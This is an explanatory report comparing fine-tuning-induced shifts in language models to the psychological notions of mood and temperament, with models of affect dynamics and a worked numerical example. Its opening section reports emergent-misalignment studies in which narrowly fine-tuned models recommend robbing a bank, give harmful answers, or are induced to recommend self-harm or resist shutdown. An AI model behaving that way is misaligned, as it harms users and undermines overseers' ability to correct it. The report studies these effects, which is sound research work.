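# Whether fine-tuning changes a language model's mood or its temperament

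## What changes in a fine-tuned model and what stays fixed

Fine-tuning means training a language model further after its main training, usually on a small dataset and for a particular purpose. For example, a company might fine-tune a general chatbot on its own support tickets to make it better at customer support. Sometimes fine-tuning also changes how the model behaves in conversations unrelated to that purpose. Psychologists use two concepts, mood and temperament, to describe such broad differences in people, and it is not obvious which, if either, describes what fine-tuning does.

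OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ten ideas, the original GPT-4o started its list with freelance work and selling valuables, while the fine-tuned model started with "Rob a bank", then a Ponzi scheme, then counterfeiting.

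For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subject areas, including car maintenance, with correct and incorrect replies. They fine-tuned models on these replies and tested them on 44 prompts about topics such as boredom, politics and what the model would do as ruler of the world. Training on incorrect replies in any of the areas led to answers that a grading model marked as malicious, illegal or unethical. Training on correct replies did not, so fine-tuning on car questions alone cannot be the cause.

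The model has none of the bad car advice in front of it when it answers, yet the tendency persists when a user opens a new conversation and asks about something else. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the tendency is a higher probability of responding in a certain way. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. A GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. This report uses *dispositional shift* to mean a change in how a model tends to respond across many unrelated situations. Researchers call the harmful kind emergent misalignment.

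The training data need not look bad. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to build 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each. The datasets read like ordinary training material, but each induces one of eight behaviours, such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers predicted the side effects correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. To be included, a dataset only had to produce the behaviour at a rate reliably above the untouched model's and in at least three responses. Some of these shifts may therefore be slight, but the car-advice model is clearly not an isolated case.

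### Weights, activations and context

A language model is a calculation on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers, and produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again.

A model's *weights* are the numbers learned in training, and they normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Its *activations* are the intermediate values it computes while processing a particular text. In its simplest form, one step in a layer is $y = Wx$, where $x$ holds the incoming activations, $W$ is a grid of weights and $y$ holds the outgoing activations. $W$ is the same for every text, while $x$ and $y$ differ from token to token.

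The *context* is all the text the model can read at a given moment, including instructions, the conversation so far and the reply in progress. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, compares it to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used in training.

Fine-tuning changes $W$. In full fine-tuning every weight can move, which is expensive for a large model. The common cheaper method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* writes the result as

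$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where $\gamma$ is a scaling constant and $A$ and $B$ are thin grids whose product has the same shape as $W$. The *rank* is the number of rows in $A$, which equals the number of columns in $B$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has almost 17 million entries; a rank-1 addition to it has 8,192. $B$ starts at zero, so at the first step of training the adapted model is exactly the original.

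These additions, called adapters, are small but effective. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on the small and medium-sized datasets typical of fine-tuning. A single rank-1 adapter is enough to produce emergent misalignment, according to follow-up work surveyed in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. Because the original weights don't change, one server can hold a single copy of them along with several adapters. The fine-tuned model may be just the original plus a small file, and an operator can restore the original by leaving out that file.

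The formula also shows why training on a narrow topic can affect a model's behavior on other topics. With the adapter in place, the layer computes $Wx + \gamma B(Ax)$ at every token of every conversation. The second term depends on the input, so it can be larger for some texts than for others, but the formula doesn't restrict it to questions about cars.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers ran 10,000 ordinary texts through models before and after narrow fine-tuning and computed the average difference in activations on the first five tokens. This difference pointed to the subject of the training, even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on risky financial advice, it decoded into words such as "stocks" and "investments". Adding a scaled-up copy of the difference to that model's activations turned its reply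 to an unrelated request into a pitch for high-growth stocks. The researchers suspect a form of overfitting, since mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the effect. Such a uniform offset may therefore be more typical of narrow training than of the broad training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

### What survives a new conversation

A lasting influence on a model's behaviour could be stored in the weights, in the text of the context, or in the activations.

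A model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next because ordinary use does not alter them. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026), a paper on why chatbots cannot keep a secret number in a guessing game, points out that all users share the same weights and that the system only reads them. What the model learns in training therefore affects every user. The weights record nothing from an individual conversation unless a developer later trains on it.

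Text in the context lasts only as long as the conversation, and software has to keep supplying it. Anthropic's programming interface, for instance, is stateless by default, so the developer's software sends the full history again with each request. Many chat products have a memory feature, but *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) places this memory outside the model, in logs and profiles from which the product selects material to insert into later prompts. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) describes the result as an appearance of remembering. A chatbot that seems gloomy in a new conversation may therefore have a note about the last one in its context. Clearing the context shows whether the gloom came from the note or from the weights, because only gloom from the weights would remain.

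Activations are a less clear case because software stores some of them temporarily. As a conversation grows, the system caches earlier results to avoid computing them twice. Deleting the cache loses time but no information, since the same weights applied to the same text produce those results again. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on how to count minds in such systems, adds that cached values have meaning only relative to the weights that produced them. If an operator swaps the original GPT-4o for the car-advice version halfway through a conversation, the transcript carries over, but the new model processes it from the beginning and computes its own activations.

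In a standard model, activations do not by themselves carry anything from one conversation to the next. Influences from both the weights and the text take effect in the activations. A steady offset in the activations from the first token of every new conversation indicates changed weights, which produce the offset again each time.

Some experimental designs break this rule. *KV-LTM* (2026) proposes saving a session's cache and restoring it later, although the text remains the record and the cache only avoids recomputation. *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) gives the model an internal state that each new observation updates, so an observation can affect later predictions after its text has dropped out of the context. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) examines a scheme that stores the shift an experience causes in the activations and adds it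 back in later sessions when the subject matches. The scheme stores one fixed average of the experience's effect, so only the part common to every later question can survive. That is rather close to what some psychologists mean by a mood, and the conclusion for a model built this way might differ from the conclusion for the models in the fine-tuning experiments, which rely on weights and text alone.

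Text and weights can also have opposite effects on a single model's behaviour. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave Google's Gemma-3-27B tasks such as impossible number puzzles and repeatedly rejected its answers. A grading model scored the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. Over eight turns, the average rose from 1.5 to 5.5, and some replies descended into capital letters and expressions of despair. This rise depended on the accumulating text. They then used 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies to number puzzles to train low-rank adapters to favour the calm replies. Across all their tests, including those without puzzles, the share of replies scoring 5 or more fell from 35% to 0.3%.

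But when the calmer model had to continue an extremely frustrated reply from partway through, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more. Fine-tuning made the model far less likely to produce such text unprompted, but it often continued in the same tone when the text was already in its context.

### Which notion fits

In this report, an *emotion* is a brief pleasant or unpleasant response to a particular event or thought. A *mood* is a temporary, diffuse pleasant or unpleasant state that affects responses to many things. A *temperament* is an individual's lasting pattern of emotional baseline, reactivity and self-regulation. A person who jumps at a barking dog has an emotion, one who is irritable all afternoon after a run of bad news is in a mood, and one who has been easily rattled since childhood has a temperament. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says researchers disagree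 about where emotion ends and mood begins. It describes one proposal that mood is a running average of recent emotional episodes.

Gemma's climbing frustration follows recent events, as an emotion or a mood would. The shift in the car-advice model is harder to classify. Like a mood, it has no particular object and affects answers about money, politics and boredom alike. But it does not follow recent events. No run of bad news preceded the question about money, and an hour of friendly conversation today does not change the weights used tomorrow. That persistence suggests a temperament, but temperament concerns affect, and recommending a bank robbery is not obviously an affective matter. It is also strange to call something a temperament when an operator can detach it as a file. Current usage does not settle the question, since Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) says in one sentence that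 models appear to have both "personalities" and "moods".

The shift after fine-tuning could be a mood, a temperament or neither, and the two terms lead to different predictions. If it is a mood, it should change with what happens to the model and eventually pass. If it is a temperament, the model's baseline should stay the same from one conversation to the next, and its reactions to praise, insult or failure should differ from the original model's in a stable way.

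All of this concerns functional organisation, meaning what causes a state, what it affects, how long it lasts and what ends it. These questions can be studied without settling whether models feel anything. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the expert consensus is that models lack subjective awareness, but researchers still apply definitions of emotion to them that don't require it. The encyclopedia's example is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Memory researchers have long worked this way. A monkey that looks longer at a new picture than at a familiar one shows recognition memory, and researchers can conclude this without first establishing what recognising feels like.

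Some scientists object to extending the practice to emotion. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux would reserve the word "emotion" for cases with evidence of conscious experience, and others with similar views prefer to say that an animal has a "temporally extended affective state" where a human would have a mood. They worry that looser language leads people to assume feelings nobody has shown. Readers who share this worry can use "mood-like" and "temperament-like" throughout without changing the question about duration, breadth and cause. Soligo and colleagues leave open whether Gemma's outbursts reflect coherent internal states, deliberate role-play or patterns learned from how people write when frustrated. The adapter cut the outbursts from 35% of replies to 0.3%, whichever explanation is right.

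## How psychology separates mood from temperament

For *The Nature of Emotion* (1994), the psychologists Paul Ekman and Richard Davidson asked leading researchers the same set of questions, including how emotions, moods and temperament differ. The editors of the second edition asked that question again in 2018, and the answers still varied. In *Distinguishing affective constructs* (2018), Kristin Naragon-Gainey sorted the concepts by their structure, by how far each is a passing state or a lasting trait, and by how people respond to their own affect.

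Most attempts to separate mood from temperament use some of the six criteria below. The entries give the usual answers, but researchers dispute several.

| Criterion | Mood | Temperament |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Hours, sometimes days | Years |
| Cause | Recent events, which the person often cannot name | Inherited biology, maturation and long experience |
| Object | Nothing in particular | Nothing in particular |
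| Breadth | Responses to many unrelated things | Responses in many kinds of situation |
| Stability | Fades, or changes with events | Relatively stable, though its expression changes with age |
| Origin | Any point in life | Early childhood |

Object and breadth mainly distinguish mood and temperament from emotion, so they do little to distinguish the two from each other. The shift in the car-advice model meets both criteria whether it is classified as a change in mood or in temperament. The classification therefore has to depend on duration, cause, stability and origin.

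### What makes something a mood

In an excerpt in the Paul Ekman Group's *Mood vs. Emotion*, Ekman first distinguishes moods from emotions by duration. He thinks an emotion lasts from seconds to minutes, so someone who reports being angry all morning has probably had a series of separate angry episodes. A mood lasts for hours and sometimes days. If the condition lasts for weeks or months, Ekman calls it an affective disorder. On his account, a permanent condition cannot be a mood, even if it resembles one in other ways.

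Ekman also says that an irritable mood lowers the threshold for anger, so that a smaller provocation is enough. The person interprets events in ways that invite an angry response, and the anger is more intense, harder to control and slower to fade. Moods have no facial expression of their own, so an observer infers irritability from seeing the person look angry many times. Ekman's last criterion is that people can usually say what triggered an emotion but not what triggered a mood, though he admits that he knows of no direct evidence for this.

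*What is an Emotion?*, a chapter in an open textbook, credits the Dutch psychologist Nico Frijda with observing that personality traits, like moods, lower the threshold for emotions. A lowered threshold alone therefore does not distinguish a mood from a trait. A colleague who snaps at three people in one afternoon may be in an irritable mood or may be an irritable person.

In the 1994 volume, Frijda distinguished an emotion from a mood more by its object than by how long it lasts. In his view, an emotion concerns something in particular, such as an insult or a dog, while a mood concerns nothing in particular. He added a third category, the sentiment, for a lasting disposition toward a specific object, such as a long-standing hatred of a neighbour. A sentiment can therefore last for years without being a temperament. In the same volume, David Watson and Lee Anna Clark used "mood" much more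 broadly, for almost any passing episode of feeling. On their account, full-blown emotions are rare, and mild moods make up most of what people feel in a day.

In 2005, Christopher Beedie, Peter Terry and Andrew Lane asked 106 people outside academic psychology how emotion differs from mood and compared the replies with 65 contributions to the academic literature. The lay respondents mentioned cause most often (65%), and 40% mentioned duration. Among the academic authors, 62% mentioned duration, 41% mentioned whether the state is directed at something, and only 31% mentioned cause.

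Official definitions of mood also vary. *Emotions, Moods, and Affective States* (Rust, 2026) quotes two that the American Psychological Association currently offers. One defines mood as a short-lived emotional state, and the other as a disposition to respond emotionally in a particular way, which may last for hours, days or weeks. These differ in kind, because a person can have a disposition without feeling anything at the moment. Some philosophers have built theories of mood on the idea that it is a disposition. The 1980 edition of the American psychiatric manual, DSM-III, compared emotion to weather and mood to climate, but a psychopathology textbook from the same year treated mood, emotion, affect and feeling as the same thing.

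The psychologist Richard Lazarus offered a way to reconcile some of these views by treating an emotion as an evaluation of one encounter and a mood as an evaluation of how life is going overall. For example, a person might feel fear on meeting a tiger, but be in a low mood because most things went badly that month. Rust points out that this would explain why people struggle to name the cause of a mood, since a mood would average many small causes and no single one would stand out.

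### Temperament as reactivity and self-regulation

The most influential modern account of temperament comes from the developmental psychologist Mary Rothbart. She defines it as constitutionally based individual differences in reactivity and self-regulation, where "constitutionally" means rooted in a person's biology. Reactivity is how quickly and strongly a child's emotions, movement and attention respond to an event. Self-regulation is what the child does to raise or lower that response, such as looking away from a frightening toy. MacNeill and Pérez-Edgar (2020) stress that Rothbart treats the two as independent, so a child who reacts strongly may still calm down quickly.

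Rothbart identified three broad dimensions of temperament using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which measurements rise and fall together. Surgency combines activity, positive anticipation and the search for stimulation. Negative affect combines fear, frustration, sadness and discomfort. Effortful control is the ability to hold back a dominant response and carry out a different one, and it develops later, along with attention. Children high in negative affect have fewer behavioural problems if they are also high in effortful control, so describing only how negative someone tends to be would leave out a part of temperament that matters for how they behave.

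Alexander Thomas and Stella Chess, who began following infants in New York in the 1950s, described temperament using nine traits. One was mood, by which they meant a child's general tendency to be cheerful or unhappy. This lasting trait is close to what formal models call a baseline. Elsewhere in psychology, "mood" means a passing state, and this difference in usage helps explain why mood and temperament get confused.

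A textbook chapter, *Individual Differences in Emotion and Its Regulation*, defines temperament much as Rothbart does, but adds that the differences must be consistent across situations and relatively stable over time. Its evidence for a biological origin includes twin studies, in which identical twins resemble each other in emotion and regulation more than fraternal twins do. The chapter also links problems with self-regulation to negative parenting and, for adopted children, to unstable placements, so biology is not the only influence. Fu and Pérez-Edgar (2015), in *Temperament Development, Theories of*, include early appearance in their definition.

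Psychologists identify temperament by observing steady patterns of reaction, not by inspecting genes. They then explain those patterns by heredity, though specific biological correlates have proved hard to confirm. It seems reasonable, then, to treat biological origin as a claim about why people have temperaments, and to use the pattern itself to decide whether something else has one. If temperament must have a biological origin, language models cannot have one, and the answer to this report's question is "neither" or "mood".

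Researchers also disagree on whether temperament is emotional at all. Watson and Clark put emotional traits at its core, while Lindsay Bowman and Nathan Fox, in the 2018 edition, distinguished temperament from emotion. On Bowman and Fox's view, a stable change in behavior can more easily count as a change of temperament even if nothing emotional has changed.

In 1993, the psychiatrist Robert Cloninger and his colleagues published a model that divides personality into temperament and character. Temperament consists of automatic responses to danger, novelty and reward, so a man who starts to panic at small setbacks has changed in temperament. Its four dimensions are novelty seeking, harm avoidance, reward dependence and persistence. Character consists of a person's goals, values and self-concept, so a man who starts to recommend fraud to his friends has changed in character. Its three dimensions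 are self-directedness, cooperativeness and self-transcendence. Cloninger held that people inherit temperament and that it changes little after childhood, while character matures through insight and social learning.

Later twin studies, including one that Cloninger co-wrote, found that character traits are heritable too, which weakens his claim that temperament and character have different origins. His distinction between how strongly someone reacts and what they value is still useful without the genetics, because a change in values can be broad and lasting without being a change in mood or temperament.

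### How stable temperament is and how far it can change

Temperament is less fixed than people tend to think. Jerome Kagan and his colleagues showed unfamiliar objects and sounds to four-month-old infants. They called infants highly reactive if they thrashed and cried, and low reactive if they stayed relaxed. At 14 and 21 months, most of the highly reactive children were fearful of unfamiliar events, while the low reactive children showed little fear. By four and a half, only a modest proportion still fitted the profile their early reactions predicted. As teenagers, though, the highly reactive group were still more likely to be subdued in unfamiliar situations and anxious about the future.

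MacNeill and Pérez-Edgar report that behavioural inhibition, a tendency to withdraw from unfamiliar people and things, is stable in 30–40% of children through middle childhood. That is enough for inhibition in a toddler to help predict inhibition at seven, though most children do not show a stable pattern.

Temperament and personality become more stable with age. In 2000, Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined the results of long-term studies of both to measure rank-order stability, a correlation that is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to others and 0 if the later order is unrelated to the earlier one. Over intervals of about seven years, it was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. The correlation doesn't measure changes in the average level, so it would stay the same if everyone in a group became two points calmer.

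Interventions can change personality traits too. In 2017 Roberts and colleagues reviewed 207 studies that had measured traits before and after an intervention, mostly some form of therapy. Traits changed by about 0.37 of a standard deviation over an average of 24 weeks, and emotional stability changed the most. Part of this may be recovery from a bad period, since people tend to seek help when they feel worst, which affects their answers to the first questionnaire. Recovery probably doesn't explain all of the change, because experiments with comparison groups also found changes, and these persisted at follow-up.

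A disposition can be a temperament even if someone else can change it, though the speed and ease of the change might count against it. A few months of therapy shift a person's emotional stability by a fraction of the ordinary difference between people. A therapist also can't simply restore the previous temperament, whereas fine-tuning can sometimes be undone by leaving out the file that stores the changes.

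### Moods and temperaments as control settings

These criteria describe the outward features of moods and temperaments. In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions*, Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) proposed a mechanism in terms that could apply to a machine.

Oatley and Johnson-Laird picture the mind as a hierarchy of fairly self-contained processors, each with its own goal. When circumstances change, the system has to decide quickly which goal comes first. Deliberate reasoning could do this, but it is slow and prone to mistakes. They therefore suppose that the processors communicate through two kinds of signal. Propositional signals carry structured content, such as a description of the world or an instruction to a particular processor. Emotion signals have no content and spread through the whole system like a hormone, switching some processors on and others off and holding the system in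 that arrangement.

Oatley and Johnson-Laird give the example of a person watching television alone in an empty house who hears a door open. The fright interrupts the watching, puts the whole system into a mode of readiness for escape, and then keeps the person vigilant for a while, before any careful reasoning about who might be at the door. They propose at least five such modes: happiness, sadness, anxiety, anger and disgust. Each occurs at a typical turning point in a plan. Anger, for instance, occurs when something frustrates an active plan, and it prepares the person to try harder or to attack. Each mode tends to inhibit the others, and an emotion is more intense when more of the system is locked into its mode.

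In this theory, a temperament is an enduring predisposition to emotion. In a person with an anxious temperament, the system enters the anxious mode easily, year after year. Oatley and Johnson-Laird think the word "mood" is ambiguous. It can mean a temporary predisposition, so that the anxious mode is easier to enter this evening than usual. It can also mean that the system is already in the mode at low intensity and stays there for minutes or hours. Both meanings appear in the official definitions quoted above, and in this theory they describe different facts about the mechanism.

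A mood is roughly like the current setting of an electric heater's thermostat, and a temperament is like the way the manufacturer built the thermostat. Someone can change the setting without rebuilding the thermostat. Unlike the setting, a mood adjusts itself in response to events, and later researchers described this adjustment with equations. Oatley and Johnson-Laird did not, and they wrote that only simulation could fully specify how the system would behave.

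### Mood as a running average of surprises

*Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) builds on an experiment in which people repeatedly chose between a certain sum of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, they rated how happy they were at that moment. Their happiness reflected whether things were going better than expected, not how much they had earned so far. A smartphone version with 18,420 participants gave the same result.

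The model behind this finding adds up recent events and gives less weight to older ones:

$$\text{Happiness}_t = w_0 + w_1\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}CR_j + w_2\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}EV_j + w_3\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}RPE_j$$

Here $CR_j$ is the certain reward, if the person took it on trial $j$. If the person gambled, $EV_j$ is the gamble's average payoff, and $RPE_j$ is the reward prediction error, which is the actual outcome minus that average. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ determine how much each matters. The forgetting factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.8$, an event five trials ago counts about a third as much as one that has just happened.

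The constant $w_0$ is the rating the model predicts for someone to whom nothing has recently happened, and it can differ from person to person. The terms after it rise and fall with experience. The equation therefore separates a person's lasting level from their passing mood.

Eldar and colleagues argue that such a mood is useful. An animal that looks for fruit can learn separately how much each tree bears. But if rain has made all the trees more fruitful, learning about each one separately wastes time. The animal does better to keep a running average of its recent surprises:

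$$m_{t+1} = m_t + \eta\big((r_t - v_t) - m_t\big)$$

The reward is $r_t$, the expected reward is $v_t$, and $\eta$ sets how fast the average moves. The animal adds a portion of its mood, $m_t$, to each new reward when it updates its expectations. After several good trees, fruit seems better than it is, so expectations for the next trees rise faster. Once expectations have caught up, the surprises stop and the mood fades. The good mood is no longer useful by then, and if it continued, the animal would overestimate the trees.

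In one experiment that Eldar and colleagues describe, participants won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune between two slot-machine games. The machines in both games had similar chances of paying out. Among participants who had reported being emotionally unstable, those who won the draw later preferred machines from the second game, which they had played in a better mood. Those who lost preferred machines from the first game. The groups were small, with 28 people each for the behavioural results, but the experiment still separates mood from temperament. The draw produced the mood, and a more lasting trait affected how much difference the draw made.

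Daniel Bennett, Guy Davidson and Yael Niv generalised the idea in 2022. In their model, mood is a leaky running total, in which older contributions fade, of *advantage*, or how much better an action turns out than the person's usual way of acting would have. Using advantage lets the model account for the effects of unchosen alternatives, as when someone who won a small prize feels worse on learning that the other option paid more.

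The right averaging period is uncertain, and there may be more than one. In a week-long smartphone experiment, Eldar et al. recorded brain activity and heart rate while people learned which choices brought rewards. When the recordings carried clearer traces of a fast learning process, mood tended to improve a few hours later. Clearer traces of a slow learning process predicted an improvement one day later. *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood* reports that early outcomes in a gambling task affected reported mood more than recent ones did. If the first few outcomes affect mood for the whole session, someone who began badly will report low mood throughout, and a researcher who sees only that session could mistake it for the person's normal level.

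### Affect that returns to a personal baseline

Running-average models explain what moves a mood, while another family of models describes how affect recovers. Peter Kuppens and colleagues proposed in 2010 that each person has a home base toward which their affect keeps returning, and that people differ in where it lies, how much their affect varies around it and how strongly it pulls them back. Eldar and colleagues also cite evidence that happiness eventually returns to a baseline even after an event as large as a lottery win.

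*A Formal Theory of Mood Instability* (Zavlis, Bentall and colleagues, 2025) brings together the quantities that researchers estimate from repeated measurements. *Inertia* is the tendency of affect to resist change. Researchers usually estimate it as an autocorrelation, the correlation between a person's affect at one time and at the next. *Reactivity* is the strength of the response to an event, and researchers estimate it by relating changes in affect to how the person evaluated the event. *Instability* is the tendency of affect to fluctuate rapidly, and is roughly the opposite of inertia.

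These quantities distinguish people who would share a simple label. In people with depression, negative emotions carry over strongly from one moment to the next. People with borderline personality disorder react more strongly to events than most people do, whereas people with major depression react less strongly. Someone can therefore have both a low average mood and muted reactions. If a person or a model is described only as having become "more negative", it is unclear which of these quantities has changed.

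An event also does not have a fixed size apart from the person who meets it. Zavlis and colleagues use a formula for the felt value of an outcome:

$$V(R) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\pi(R-\mu)}}$$

$R$ is the outcome, $\mu$ is the reference level the person hoped for or expected, and $\pi$ is the weight the person gives to the difference. A value of 0.5 is neutral. For a student with a grade of 80 and $\pi = 0.1$, the value is 0.73 if the student hoped for 70 and 0.27 if the student hoped for 90. With $\pi = 0.3$, the second value drops to 0.05. The same grade can please one student and disappoint others to different degrees, so a fair comparison of reactivity has to take expectations into account.

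Lan (2026), in *Towards Human-Like Interaction*, draws a similar distinction in software. Lan describes a module that works alongside a language model and stores enduring traits, slower-changing mood and transient affect as separate variables, each with its own rule for updating. Lan warns against inferring one from another from behaviour alone. An agent that grows cautious after a partner repeatedly lets it down may have learned a fact about that partner, its relationship with the partner may have changed, or it may have become more cautious in general. In Lan's module, an experimenter can look up which variable changed. Ordinary language models and people have no such labelled variables, so an experimenter has to distinguish mood from temperament by how affect behaves over time.

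### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose that affect at step $t$ is $m(t)$, with negative numbers for unpleasant affect, and that it changes according to

$$m(t+1) = b + \varphi\,(m(t) - b) + \kappa\, e(t)$$

The baseline is $b$, and the persistence $\varphi$ is the share of any distance from the baseline that remains after one step. The reactivity is $\kappa$, and $e(t)$ is an event, measured relative to what the individual expected. The mood is the distance $m(t) - b$, which events produce and which fades over time. The temperament consists of $b$, $\varphi$ and $\kappa$, which stay the same as the mood changes. Reactivity in Rothbart's sense corresponds to $\kappa$, and part of self-regulation corresponds to a low $\varphi$. The running average from the previous pages has the same form, with $b = 0$, $\varphi = 1 - \eta$ and $\kappa = \eta$.

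Ana has a baseline of 0 and Ben has a baseline of −2. Both have $\varphi = 0.8$ and $\kappa = 1$, and both are at their baselines when the same bad event of −5 happens. Ana drops to −5 and Ben to −7. One step later, 80% of the drop remains, so Ana is at −4 and Ben is at −2 + 0.8 × (−5) = −6. In general, $k$ steps after the event,

$$m = b + \varphi^{\,k-1}\kappa e$$

Ben is always exactly 2 points below Ana. They react equally strongly and recover equally fast, each losing half of the disturbance in about three steps, so they differ only in the level they settle at.

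Suppose a researcher takes one reading from Ana five steps after the event, when she is at −2.05, and one from Ben before the event, when he is at −2. The readings are nearly identical, although Ana is in a bad mood that will soon pass and Ben is in his normal state.

A short wait would distinguish Ana from Ben, but it would not distinguish Cleo from Ben. Cleo has the same baseline as Ana, 0, and the same reactivity, but her persistence is 0.99. She had an event of −5, and 92 steps later she is still at about −2. Over the next five steps, she rises by only 0.1, which ordinary measurement error would hide. Several readings in a row may therefore look the same for Cleo, whose mood fades very slowly, and Ben, who has a lowered baseline.

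A new event separates them. The table follows all three after an event of −5, with Ben and Cleo both starting from −2.

| Steps after the event | Ana (b = 0, φ = 0.8) | Ben (b = −2, φ = 0.8) | Cleo (b = 0, φ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 | −5.00 | −7.00 | −6.98 |
| 2 | −4.00 | −6.00 | −6.91 |
| 5 | −2.05 | −4.05 | −6.70 |
| 10 | −0.67 | −2.67 | −6.38 |
| 20 | −0.07 | −2.07 | −5.77 |
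| 50 | 0.00 | −2.00 | −4.27 |
| 200 | 0.00 | −2.00 | −0.94 |

Immediately after the event, Ben and Cleo still look alike. By the tenth step, Ben has almost returned to −2, while Cleo has barely moved. After about 125 steps, Cleo rises past −2, which Ben never does, and continues toward 0.

The disturbance helps because a system at rest gives no information about how it recovers. Take three successive readings $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ during a quiet stretch in which nothing new happens. The equation then gives

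$$\varphi = \frac{m_3 - m_2}{m_2 - m_1}, \qquad b = \frac{m_2 - \varphi m_1}{1-\varphi}$$

After the event, Ben's readings are −7, −6 and −5.2, which give the correct values, $\varphi$ = 0.8 and $b$ = −2. Before the event, his readings are all −2, so the first fraction is zero divided by zero. Those earlier readings fit a baseline of −2 with any persistence, and they also fit a mood that never fades ($\varphi = 1$). The readings after the event rule out $\varphi = 1$, because affect would then have dropped to −7 and stayed there.

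Three readings are enough only if they are exact. If the researcher rounds Ben's numbers to −7, −6 and −5, the formula gives $\varphi = 1$ and no baseline can be calculated. In practice, a researcher has to repeat the disturbance or follow the recovery until it levels off. The researcher also has to know how large the event was, because a reactivity of 2 with an event of −2.5 produces the same curve as a reactivity of 1 with an event of −5. To compare two individuals' reactivity, the researcher therefore has to give both the same event and allow for what each expected.

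Even a well-measured low average can have a different source from a low $b$. Eldar and colleagues point out that someone who learns less from bad surprises than from good ones will become too optimistic and then be disappointed again and again. Suppose, again as an illustration, that outcomes are +1 or −1 with equal chances, and that the person's learning rate is 0.2 for outcomes better than expected and 0.1 for worse ones. Expectations settle, on average, at the value $v$ where the upward and downward adjustments balance:

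$$0.2\,(1 - v) = 0.1\,(1 + v), \qquad v = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The average outcome is 0, so the average surprise is −1/3, and a mood that averages recent surprises stays around −1/3 for as long as the person lives in that world. The baseline in the equation is 0, but the mood stays low because the person's steady habit of learning keeps producing disappointments. If the person moved to a world where every outcome was the same, expectations would catch up, the surprises would stop and the person's mood would return to 0, while Ben's would stay at −2.

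## Philosophical accounts on which moods are themselves dispositions

In the worked example, Ana's mood is a level that rises and falls, while her lasting dispositions make up her temperament. Several philosophers and psychologists distinguish the two differently. They think a mood is itself a disposition, meaning a tendency to respond in a certain way if something triggers it. Someone can be in an irritable mood during an hour when nothing irritates them, just as a glass in a cupboard is fragile even though nothing is striking it.

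If moods are themselves dispositions, a broad new tendency in a fine-tuned model is not by itself evidence of a changed temperament. Stout (2022), in *Dormant and active emotional states*, distinguishes two levels of disposition. A father who is still angry with his son for crashing the car is disposed to express that anger, even while thinking about something else. An irascible man is disposed to become angry. Stout calls this a second-order disposition and points out that some moods, such as irritability, have the same structure. Irritability may pass too quickly to be a character trait, so a disposition can be broad without being a trait.

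### Moods as changes in how the mind operates

In 1989 the philosopher Paul Griffiths proposed that moods are higher-order functional states. We identify a functional state by its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. For example, a phone enters battery-saving mode when its charge runs low, and then the same tap opens an app more slowly, the screen dims sooner and emails stop arriving automatically. This mode is a higher-order state because it changes many links between inputs and outputs at once. Irritability also changes many such links, so a remark that makes a cheerful person laugh may make an irritable person angry. Griffiths argued that this account fits the everyday idea of a mood. He also thought it more likely to match the organisation of the brain than a theory that predicts the same behaviour without dividing states into levels.

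Fine-tuning also changes many links between inputs and outputs, but the causes of a functional state matter as much as its effects. A phone, for example, enters and leaves battery-saving mode as its charge changes. Similarly, a dispositional shift would be a mood in Griffiths's sense only if it were one of several modes that the model moves between as it processes text. A shift that only further training can produce or remove is more like a software update that makes the screen dimmer in every mode.

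*Towards a computational theory of mood* (Sizer, 2000) identifies moods with processes of the mind's functional architecture, the basic operations by which the mind stores, retrieves and attends to information. These operations work roughly as a computer's operating system handles documents, whatever they contain. Sizer's dissertation, *A Theory of Moods and Their Place in Our Science of Mind* (2000), describes moods as biases in these operations. For example, a mood might make unhappy memories easier to retrieve, whether the person is thinking about work or a holiday. On this view, moods affect how people think rather than what in particular they think about. *I Don't Feel like That!* (Cassaghi, 2022) reports that the evidence Sizer reviews links positive moods to a wider range of information and unusual associations, and some negative moods to a focus on detail.

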